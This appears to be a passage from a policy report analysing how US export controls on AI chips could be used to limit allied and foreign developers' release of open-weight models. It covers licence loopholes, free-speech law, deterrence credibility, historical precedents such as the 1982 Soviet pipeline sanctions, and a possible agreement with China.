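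To close this gap, the condition has to cover every model the buyer trains, on any hardware. If BIS instead counted a model's full training only when the new chips did some of it, the company could train the whole model on its old chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, 8,000 H100s reach 10^25 operations in about 37 days, and the company can use its new chips to serve customers in the meantime. The universal validated end user status in the AI Diffusion Rule is a precedent because its geographic limits applied to a company's total computing power, not just to the latest shipment.

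The same company could rent H100s from a cloud provider in India, where a local owner needs no licence for them. The draft covers only "these chips", so it would not apply to the rented ones. A condition on all the buyer's models would apply, although BIS might never learn about the training run. Neither condition would bind a developer that owned no chips, because it would not have agreed to one.

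This is hard to fix because, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes, BIS still does not generally treat renting out computing power as an export. It would have to regulate either the Indian provider's chips, through an end-use control, or the finished weights, through a new 4E091. The same gap arises if the Riyadh company rents its licensed chips to a university, because the university has promised BIS nothing. The condition should therefore require the buyer to put the same limit in its rental contracts.

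**A small model distilled from a large one.** Suppose the company trains a private model with 5 × 10^25 operations, 100 billion active parameters and excellent hacking skills. The private model writes 5 trillion word fragments of training text, and the company uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters:

6 × 3 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^23 operations.

The small model is below the threshold by a factor of 11, so the company may publish it under the draft even if it has learned most of what made the large one dangerous. The AI Diffusion Rule's counting method would catch it by adding the 10^24 operations that generated the text (two per active parameter for each fragment) and those that trained the private model:

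9 × 10^23 + 10^24 + 5 × 10^25 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

However, this method covers too many models. A translation model trained on ordinary sentences generated by the same private model would have nearly the same compute total. Regulators can use training compute to decide which models a developer must submit for testing, but they should decide on release based on what the model can do. In 2025 BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available, and American and British government testers already have some measures of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

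If an employee of the chip buyer copies the model weights and posts them anonymously, the buyer has not broken the draft condition, because it has not published anything itself, but the effect is the same as if it had. BIS could hold the buyer responsible for any release, whoever caused it, but that would punish the victim of a theft. If BIS excused every leak, a buyer that wanted to publish could leave its weights poorly secured so that someone would leak them.

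A duty to protect the weights and promptly report any leak deals with both problems. It allows BIS to suspend further shipments to a careless buyer, though no penalty can undo the leak. The terms would also need to cover whether the company may officially release a model after its weights leak. A ban would serve little purpose once anyone could download the weights, but automatic permission would give companies a reason to stage a leak.

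A revised condition might read:

> The buyer will not publish the weights of a covered model unless BIS agrees or fails to answer within 30 days. A covered model is any model that the buyer or its corporate group trains with 10^25 operations or more, on any chips in any country. The count includes the operations used to train any unpublished model that generated more than a tenth of the training data. BIS will agree if tests show that the model adds no serious danger beyond that of models the public can already download. The buyer will put the same limit in its contracts with anyone who rents these chips. It will follow the agreed security measures for covered models and report a leak within three days. A leak is not a breach if the buyer followed those measures, but the buyer still needs BIS's agreement before publishing the model.

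The 30 days come from the Act, in which Congress recommended that period for most licensing decisions. The revised condition still has gaps. An unrelated company could buy access to the private model, use its answers to train a small model, and publish the result. BIS would also have to trust the chip buyer's account of what it had trained on rented machines.

### The free-speech objection

American developers could challenge a release limit under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. He sued because export rules required a licence before he could put the source code online.

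In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in Bernstein's favour. It treated source code as a form of speech, but Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a summary from a Columbia University project, says the court did not regard all software as expression. According to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the court objected to the licensing system because it gave officials "boundless discretion" over publication, without safeguards such as prompt decisions and judicial review.

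The precedent is weaker than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before that panel could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts should consider what the code does as well as what it expresses.

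Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read code to understand each other's ideas. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and they publish them partly so that others can check their results. A control on all published weights would very likely lead to a lawsuit from an American developer, university or website. BIS would have a better chance of winning if the control had a clear threshold, a short deadline and a right of appeal to a court. The right of appeal would be a considerable change for BIS, because judges hardly ever review its decisions.

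A foreign buyer is in a different position because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), a case about a law that required recipients of funding to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The court had ruled in 2013 that the government could not impose this requirement on American organisations, but in the 2020 case it ruled, by five votes to three, that the government could impose it on their foreign affiliates.

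The two rulings show why a contract matters less than who signs it. If BIS made an American lab promise not to publish in exchange for a permit, the lab could still challenge that condition after signing, citing the 2013 principle that the government may not deny a benefit on a basis that infringes free speech. Humain and Mistral could not make that argument about their operations abroad. Since a constitutional claim is almost the only way to get a judge to review an export decision, they would probably have no remedy in an American court.

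The 2020 case was about the government's own money, whereas a chip licence is permission for a private sale. That difference probably wouldn't help a foreign lab, because the U.S. Supreme Court based its decision on who holds constitutional rights, not on who was paying. The lab would have a better chance relying on the rights of people or companies in the United States. The court noted that foreign citizens inside the country may have some constitutional rights, and an American subsidiary that published the weights itself would have its own. American users might also claim a right to receive the model, since *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad. But the majority in 2020 refused to let American groups use their own rights to shield foreign affiliates from a funding condition, so a court might well reject a claim by users for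 the same reason.

A release limit in an ally's law would raise the question of free expression again under that ally's constitution. France, for example, would have to justify the limit under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but allows proportionate restrictions for national security.

### What could apply in France, South Korea and the Gulf

A licence condition is the only one of these measures that BIS could use today without writing a new rule. Among the countries compared here, BIS could do this only in the Gulf countries.

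| Legal means | Saudi Arabia and the UAE | France and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in a licence or approval | Available now for Humain and for Emirati buyers that still need a licence | Only after BIS creates a licence requirement |
| End-use control on training for publication | Needs a new BIS rule | Needs a new BIS rule |
| Control that includes published weights | Needs a new BIS rule, and may conflict with the protection for information | The same |
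| The country's own law | Needs a decree or similar act | Needs legislation, and in France it must fit EU law |

BIS could make a release limit a condition of renewing G42's exemption in April 2027, or add one to the next licence for Humain.

BIS would have to require a licence for France or South Korea before it could attach a condition to one. The Secretary of Commerce could add either country to the November 2026 list, but that would affect every buyer there, probably except American companies. If those companies kept their exemption, a French lab could rent new chips from one of them without agreeing to a release limit.

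The Act also allows a more precise method, in which BIS tells a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed one to sell its H20 chip in China. A similar notice could cover deliveries to a single lab in Paris. But BIS's regulations have generally tied such notices to particular dangers, such as weapons programmes, military users or supercomputers. BIS might therefore first have to adopt an end-use control on training models for publication, which would make the notice largely unnecessary.

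## Whether the threat to withhold chips would be believed

A developer deciding whether to break a release limit would care less about what US law permits than about what Washington would actually do. Cutting off chips costs the United States something too, because Nvidia loses sales, an ally takes offence, and other buyers start looking for suppliers they can rely on. The argument that chip dependence could bind allied developers needs all of these premises:

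- allied developers need US chips that they cannot soon replace;
- US law lets Washington withhold those chips;
- Washington would notice a forbidden release;
- Washington would punish the developer;
- the punishment would cost the developer more than the release gained it; and
- the ally's government would not shield the developer.

Allied developers depend on US chips, though most could work for a year or more without new ones. BIS could probably find a legal way to withhold chips. The other four premises concern bargaining, and of these only the one about noticing a release is secure.

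### Chips as a chokepoint

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, gave the standard account of how a state gains power from the networks that run through its territory. It can watch what passes through the centre (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). Their main examples were financial messaging and the internet. They argue that the state needs effective jurisdiction over the network's central points and suitable institutions and norms at home. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the state's gain as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

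The United States has the jurisdiction, through its hold over the few companies that design and make advanced AI chips, and it has an experienced licensing agency. The condition about norms is harder to meet because Washington encourages open models at home and would have to explain why it was punishing a French lab for something that Google does freely.

The threat to withhold chips is also weaker than the threat to cut a bank off from the messaging system, because a lab that can't get new chips still has its old ones. A bank that is cut off may lose the ability to make payments the same day. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* notes that American companies have no control over how customers use chips after a sale. Only rented computing resembles the payment network, since the provider can close the customer's account.

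### Proposals to enforce safety rules through chips

In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because large data centres are detectable, suppliers can exclude buyers, officials can count the chips, and very few companies make them. Governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, steer computing towards safer uses and enforce rules. The paper also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

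Later proposals apply the idea to exports. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, whose export many countries already control together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to supply any "compute haven", a country that lets developers train frontier models without safeguards. According to the paper, such a regime would also encourage smuggling, training methods that need less computing, and domestically made chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global body that would decide which buyers could receive chips and how many, partly on safety grounds.

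These proposals mostly concern unsafe training, and they suit that problem better than they suit the publication of model weights, because a compute haven needs a steady supply of new chips to stay dangerous, while a lab needs to publish only once.

Another weakness, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that export controls assume officials can check how a buyer uses its chips after the sale but give them no way to do so. One remedy is to build the checks into the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting access to open models but favours tying chip exports to safety through tamper-resistant modules that inspectors could audit. It also describes a 2025 proposal for "continuous affirmative licensing" of chips that power frontier models. If chips needed regular permission to keep running, officials could cut off a buyer quickly, but every buyer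 would have a strong reason to look for chips without that feature.

### A release is easy to see and impossible to undo

A developer that publishes weights wants people to find them, so it posts them on a well-known site and announces the release. US officials would learn of the release at the same time as everyone else, and government testers could then download the model and measure what it can do.

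Some breaches would be harder to prove. A lab could understate its training compute to stay below a threshold, or an employee could post the weights anonymously. Even if Washington noticed a release immediately, punishing the lab would not recall the copies, so the threat has to deter the lab before it publishes.

Officials sometimes learn of a release before the weights are public. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). British and American government testers published their assessment of the model's hacking skills on 23 July, before that deadline. Mistral previewed Large 4 publicly more than three weeks before it posted the weights. With that much notice, Washington could threaten to withhold chips from an allied lab if it went ahead. But a lab that expected such a threat could release the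 weights without a preview, so officials could not count on having time to make it.

### When the threat deters

Suppose that publishing a model is worth 1 to a developer, in money, reputation and new customers, and that losing its supply of US chips would cost it 5. These numbers are only illustrative. The developer does not know whether Washington would carry out the threat, but it has some idea of the probability, *p*. It will hold the model back if the expected cost is larger than the gain:

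*p* × 5 > 1, so *p* > 20 percent.

The threat deters a developer from releasing its model if the developer thinks the chance of being punished is greater than its gain from release divided by what it would lose if chips were withheld. The threat can therefore work even if the developer thinks Washington is probably bluffing. The required probability varies a good deal with the developer's position.

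| Illustrative case | Gain from release | Cost of losing US chips | Threat deters if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab in the example | 1 | 5 | 20 percent |
| Lab that already owns enough chips for two years | 1 | 2 | 50 percent |
| Company waiting for its first large delivery | 1 | 10 | 10 percent |
| Lab that only adapts other developers' models | 1 | 0.8 | Never |

Humain resembles the company waiting for a delivery of chips, and Mistral resembles the lab that already has them, though Mistral also has cloud contracts that it could not fulfil without new chips. A lab that can adapt a Chinese model on a few hundred old chips may be impossible to deter.

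The threat has to be more believable if the developer can disguise a release as a leak. If Washington has a 50 percent chance of working out who was responsible, the lab in the example holds back only when it thinks the chance of punishment for a proven breach is above 40 percent.

The developer must also believe that it will keep its chips if it complies. Suppose it puts the chance of a cut-off at 30 percent if it publishes and 15 percent if it doesn't, because Washington changes its rules often and sometimes punishes a whole country. Holding back then reduces the risk by only 15 percentage points, which is worth 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, less than the developer gains by publishing. Cutting off allies unpredictably therefore weakens their incentive to comply, even though it makes them more afraid of losing their chips.

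### Why Washington might not carry it out

Washington's decision can be illustrated with a separate set of numbers. A forbidden release does 4 units of harm, and a cut-off does the United States 2 units of harm through lost sales, a quarrel with an ally, and buyers who turn to other suppliers. Before the release, accepting 2 units of harm to prevent 4 would be worthwhile. Once the weights are public, a cut-off can't undo the 4 units and would only add 2 more.

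The only reason left to punish is to influence other developers. Suppose three more are considering similar releases, and punishing this one would make each of them 25 percentage points less likely to publish:

3 × 0.25 × 4 = 3.

That is more than 2, so the cut-off is worthwhile. If only one other developer is watching, the cut-off is worth 1, which is too little to justify it. A lab that works this out will conclude that Washington would not punish the breach, and will publish.

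Very few allied developers can train a model capable enough to cause concern, so few would be watching whether the US carries out its threat. The harm from a release may also be small if China has already published a similar model. If that harm is 0.5 instead of 4, deterring the same three developers is worth less than 0.4. Chinese open-weight models therefore make a threat against allies less believable as well as less useful.

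A smaller penalty might be a better deterrent than a complete cut-off. Delaying a lab's next delivery by six months might mean a loss of 1.5 for the lab and do very little harm to the United States. If the lab thinks the delay is 80 percent likely, its expected loss is 1.2, which is more than it gains from publishing. If it thinks a complete cut-off is only 10 percent likely, its expected loss is 0.5, which is less than it gains.

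American officials can also set up export controls so that they can punish a company without making a new decision. They could punish Humain by leaving its next licence application unanswered, or G42 by letting its approval expire in April 2027. A threat against Mistral, a French lab, is harder to believe because officials would have to create a licence requirement and defend it publicly.

### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

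The United States has tried withholding technology from allied companies before. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban was meant to hinder a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended it to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made such equipment under American licences (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

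The Europeans depended heavily on American parts. General Electric supplied AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy with key parts for the turbines that drove the pipeline's compressors. According to another Congressional Research Service (1982) paper, only Alsthom-Atlantique in France had the facilities to make the rotors itself, and its licence from General Electric barred it from selling them to others for this purpose. American control over these parts was at least as tight as it is over AI chips today.

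The allied governments defied Washington anyway. France ordered the American company Dresser's French subsidiary to deliver its compressors. The freighter Borodine left Le Havre with three of them in late August, according to *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*. Washington then banned exports of American goods and technology to Dresser France and the contractor Creusot-Loire. Britain, West Germany and Italy also told their companies to carry out their contracts. Washington planned more limited sanctions for the British company John Brown. Some American rotors had reached Europe before the ban, so firms could ship what they already had, much as a lab can publish a model it has already trained.

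Reagan soon faced opposition at home too. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote* covered an attempt in the House to overturn the policy. At a hearing described in the Joint Economic Committee's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* (1982), chairman Henry Reuss complained that the administration had no clear legal basis for its policy and no criteria for lifting the sanctions. A company under sanctions could not have known what it had to do to end them.

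On 12 November 1982, less than three months after the first penalties, Reagan told the British prime minister that he was lifting them (Reagan, *Reagan letter to Thatcher*, 1982). He presented this as part of an allied agreement on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France publicly dissociated itself from the agreement (Press, *France remains apart from gasline accord*, 1982). The pipeline began delivering gas to Western Europe in 1984.

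Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) defended the sanctions for drawing attention to the Soviet economy's vulnerability to Western trade restrictions. The sanctions may also have helped to bring about the talks on trade with Moscow. But they did not make the companies comply, which a release limit would have to do. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) attributes the failure partly to Washington, which neither showed that it would bear the costs nor prepared for resistance. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, makes a similar point. To keep a campaign promise, Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union, so he was asking Europeans to give up a trade while American farmers resumed theirs. A French government could make the same objection today if Washington told Mistral to withhold its weights while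 OpenAI and Google published theirs.

The 1982 pipeline dispute is not an exact parallel. The pipeline mattered a great deal to Western Europe's economies, and France might not fight as hard for one model release. Chips are also harder to replace than turbine parts. Still, Washington's allies depended on American parts in 1982, and Washington believed it had the legal power to act. It gave way because its allies resisted and the penalties hurt its own side.

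### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

Washington later persuaded two allies to restrict their own companies, but persuading them took much longer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China, and from 2019 the Dutch government did not license their sale there. Japan's Tokyo Electron and Nikon make other important chipmaking tools.

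In October 2022 the United States stopped its chip equipment makers from supplying advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. It then asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and the Netherlands began controlling some of ASML's less advanced machines in September. It took Washington nine to eleven months to get these measures, after several years of discussion about the most advanced machines.

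Japan and the Netherlands acted under their own laws, and neither named China as the target. The United States could have threatened to claim jurisdiction over many foreign tools because they contain American parts. It could also offer exemptions, and in December 2024 BIS exempted both countries from a new foreign direct product rule on chipmaking tools because their own controls were similar.

This case differs from the pipeline mainly because American toolmakers had already lost Chinese sales when Washington approached the allies, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could not complain that their American competitors were getting a better deal. The allies also shared some of the American concern about Chinese military technology. But those controls covered sales to a rival country, and an allied government would probably find it harder to stop its own researchers from publishing their work. The Dutch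 and Japanese example makes an allied law on open weights look possible, provided that Washington accepts the same limit and allows a year or more to negotiate it.

### Two recent tests

President Trump has already threatened to withhold chips from allies over an unrelated policy. In August 2025 he wrote that countries with digital services taxes, which fall mainly on large American technology firms, would face tariffs and "Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" (The Star, *Trump vows export curbs, tariffs in digital tax reprisal*, 2025). Canada had dropped its planned tax that June to help its trade talks, while Britain had kept its 2 percent tax and still obtained a trade deal (Euronews, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*, 2025).

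The United States did not follow up with a licence requirement for chips sold to Britain or France. In June 2026 Trump was again threatening European countries over such taxes, this time with a 100 percent tariff (Binkley 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*), so the chip threat had evidently not settled the dispute. A lab in Paris would be justified in thinking the next chip threat unlikely to be carried out, at least until BIS starts drafting a rule.

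The threat is more believable because of the June 2026 order that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order harmed users in allied countries as well as an American company, and the Commerce Department gave no warning. The department did not intend to punish allies, but they can no longer assume that Washington would never cut them off from important technology.

However, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions four days later, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Users abroad got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days. A threatened lab might conclude that Washington is quick to impose a cut-off but will not keep it up for long. Withholding chips that briefly would put little pressure on a lab with a full data centre, which can easily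 wait 19 days for its next delivery.

### Whether an ally's government would shield the developer

The pipeline dispute shows that allied governments can treat pressure on one company as an attack on their own authority. They now have other ways to respond. Since December 2023, EU law has allowed the Union to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs or shutting foreign firms out of public contracts, when another country uses trade restrictions to force a change in policy. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines or the engineers who maintain them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's chips need.

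An ally's threat to withhold ASML's machines or Korean memory would have the same credibility problem as Washington's, because Europeans and Koreans would eventually have fewer AI chips too. It would be more likely to help its lab quietly, by lending it chips from a public supercomputer or paying for computing elsewhere. That help would reduce the lab's loss from being cut off, so Washington's threat would have to be more believable to deter it. If the government covered 3 of the 5 units of loss in the example, the lab would have to see more than a 50 percent chance that Washington would carry out the threat, up from 20 percent.

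The form of the punishment would affect how hard the ally resists. Requiring licences for chip exports to all of France would harm hospitals, car makers and cloud companies that have never published a model. Some would blame Mistral and ask the French government to restrain it, but more would probably blame Washington. A notice aimed at one lab would give the French government less to defend, but France did defend a single company in 1982, Dresser's French subsidiary, even though its parent was American.

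In the Gulf, by contrast, the state owns or funds the main developers. Abu Dhabi's government would weigh the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon releases against its plans for a 5-gigawatt campus, which is worth much more to it. The government has already pushed G42 away from Chinese suppliers. If Washington asked the UAE to limit Falcon releases, it would probably comply, particularly if the request stayed private. Canada is less able to resist the United States than the EU is, and its developer Cohere rents much of its computing from American companies.

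### Driving allies to other suppliers

Critics of using chips as leverage say that it encourages buyers to seek alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. European governments had been allies of the United States for decades, but they paid for their own system, Galileo, because they could not be sure of its assurances. A threat to withhold chips may likewise drive some buyers away, even if Washington never carries it out.

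The reactions to the June 2026 order fit this pattern. French and Dutch politicians from rival parties called for AI sovereignty (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). In South Korea, Upstage founder Sung Kim called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, also reports that shares in China's Z.ai rose by more than 30 percent in a day after it released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that nobody could withdraw. Punishing a lab for publishing open weights would give Chinese chipmakers the same selling point.

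An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai already describes American chip policy as a global licensing system in which a country's ability to train its own frontier models may depend on White House approval. This overstates current policy, since most allies need no licence, but the description would become much more accurate if the US enforced a limit on open-weight releases by withholding chips.

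Replacing American chips would take allies a long time. Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, offered its first services in 2016, and a lab facing a cut-off next year could not escape it by investing in a French chip designer. The United States would bear the loss later, when it had less influence over everything it uses chips to bargain for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that if advanced chips became plentiful, restrictions on most countries would become useless and only alienate them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that labs are already adapting, citing DeepSeek's efficient models.

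If the critics are right, Washington should use the threat rarely and for something important, not to block a model slightly better than Mistral Large 4. The threat might be worth using to stop the release of a model that could help many more people carry out catastrophic attacks, and allied governments would probably share that aim.

### A limit that China also accepts

The strongest objection to restricting allied developers is that Chinese companies would keep publishing open-weight models, as they would if Washington restricted only American developers. If Mistral had withheld Large 4, anyone could have downloaded a better Chinese model.

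This argument holds for a limit on allies alone, but not for one that China also accepts, because allied developers could then undermine the deal. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on an agreed test of dangerous abilities, and China and the United States agree that nobody under their jurisdiction will publish one that scores above 110 without approval. If a Paris lab can still publish a model that scores 120, Chinese companies will have given up users and prestige to a European competitor, and the dangerous model will be public anyway. China would have good reason to refuse the deal unless other countries joined, and the United States could use its influence over chip buyers to help bring them in.

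Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, and it has evidently judged the releases so far acceptable. He argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the government already controls the domestic internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds about allowing releases.

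In July 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry reportedly discussed export controls on closed and open models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says the options included simple licensing for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. On 16 October Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access over the internet. The US control of January 2025 also left online access alone, but China's proposal lacks its blanket exemption for open weights.

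So far, registration has been easy to complete. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days after the proposal, an account linked to Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies can carry on commercialising their models "as usual". Beijing's main aim seems to be keeping valuable technology under its control, and safety may be secondary. But officials could later add a safety test to the registration system.

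DeepSeek has voluntarily gone further. A policy it published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models. An international limit could use a similar comparison, since a model adds little danger if a similar one is already public. DeepSeek can change its policy at any time, and other Chinese developers have made no such promise.

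China would give up a lot by limiting open releases, which have attracted investment and talent to its start-ups and spread its technology. Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return, which would make it easier for Chinese labs to earn money from closed models. But relaxing them would also increase a rival's computing power, so the offer would be justified only if the limit prevented something worse.

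Compliance would be easier to check than in most arms control, because any government could see a release and test the weights. But even a single breach could not be undone. An agreement would therefore need tests before publication and a clause that lifted the limit on models of similar ability for everyone else after a breach. Otherwise the companies that kept the rule would lose users to the one that broke it, without making anyone safer.

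Such an agreement would also make a threat to withhold chips more believable. In the earlier example, Chinese releases reduced the harm of an allied release from 4 to 0.5, so the drawbacks of punishing it outweighed the benefits. If Chinese companies held back comparable models, the harm would return to 4, and the benefit of deterring three other developers would again be 3, compared with drawbacks of 2. The French government would also have less reason to shield a lab that had broken a rule its American and Chinese competitors were following. But Washington would first have to put the same limit on OpenAI, Google and Meta.
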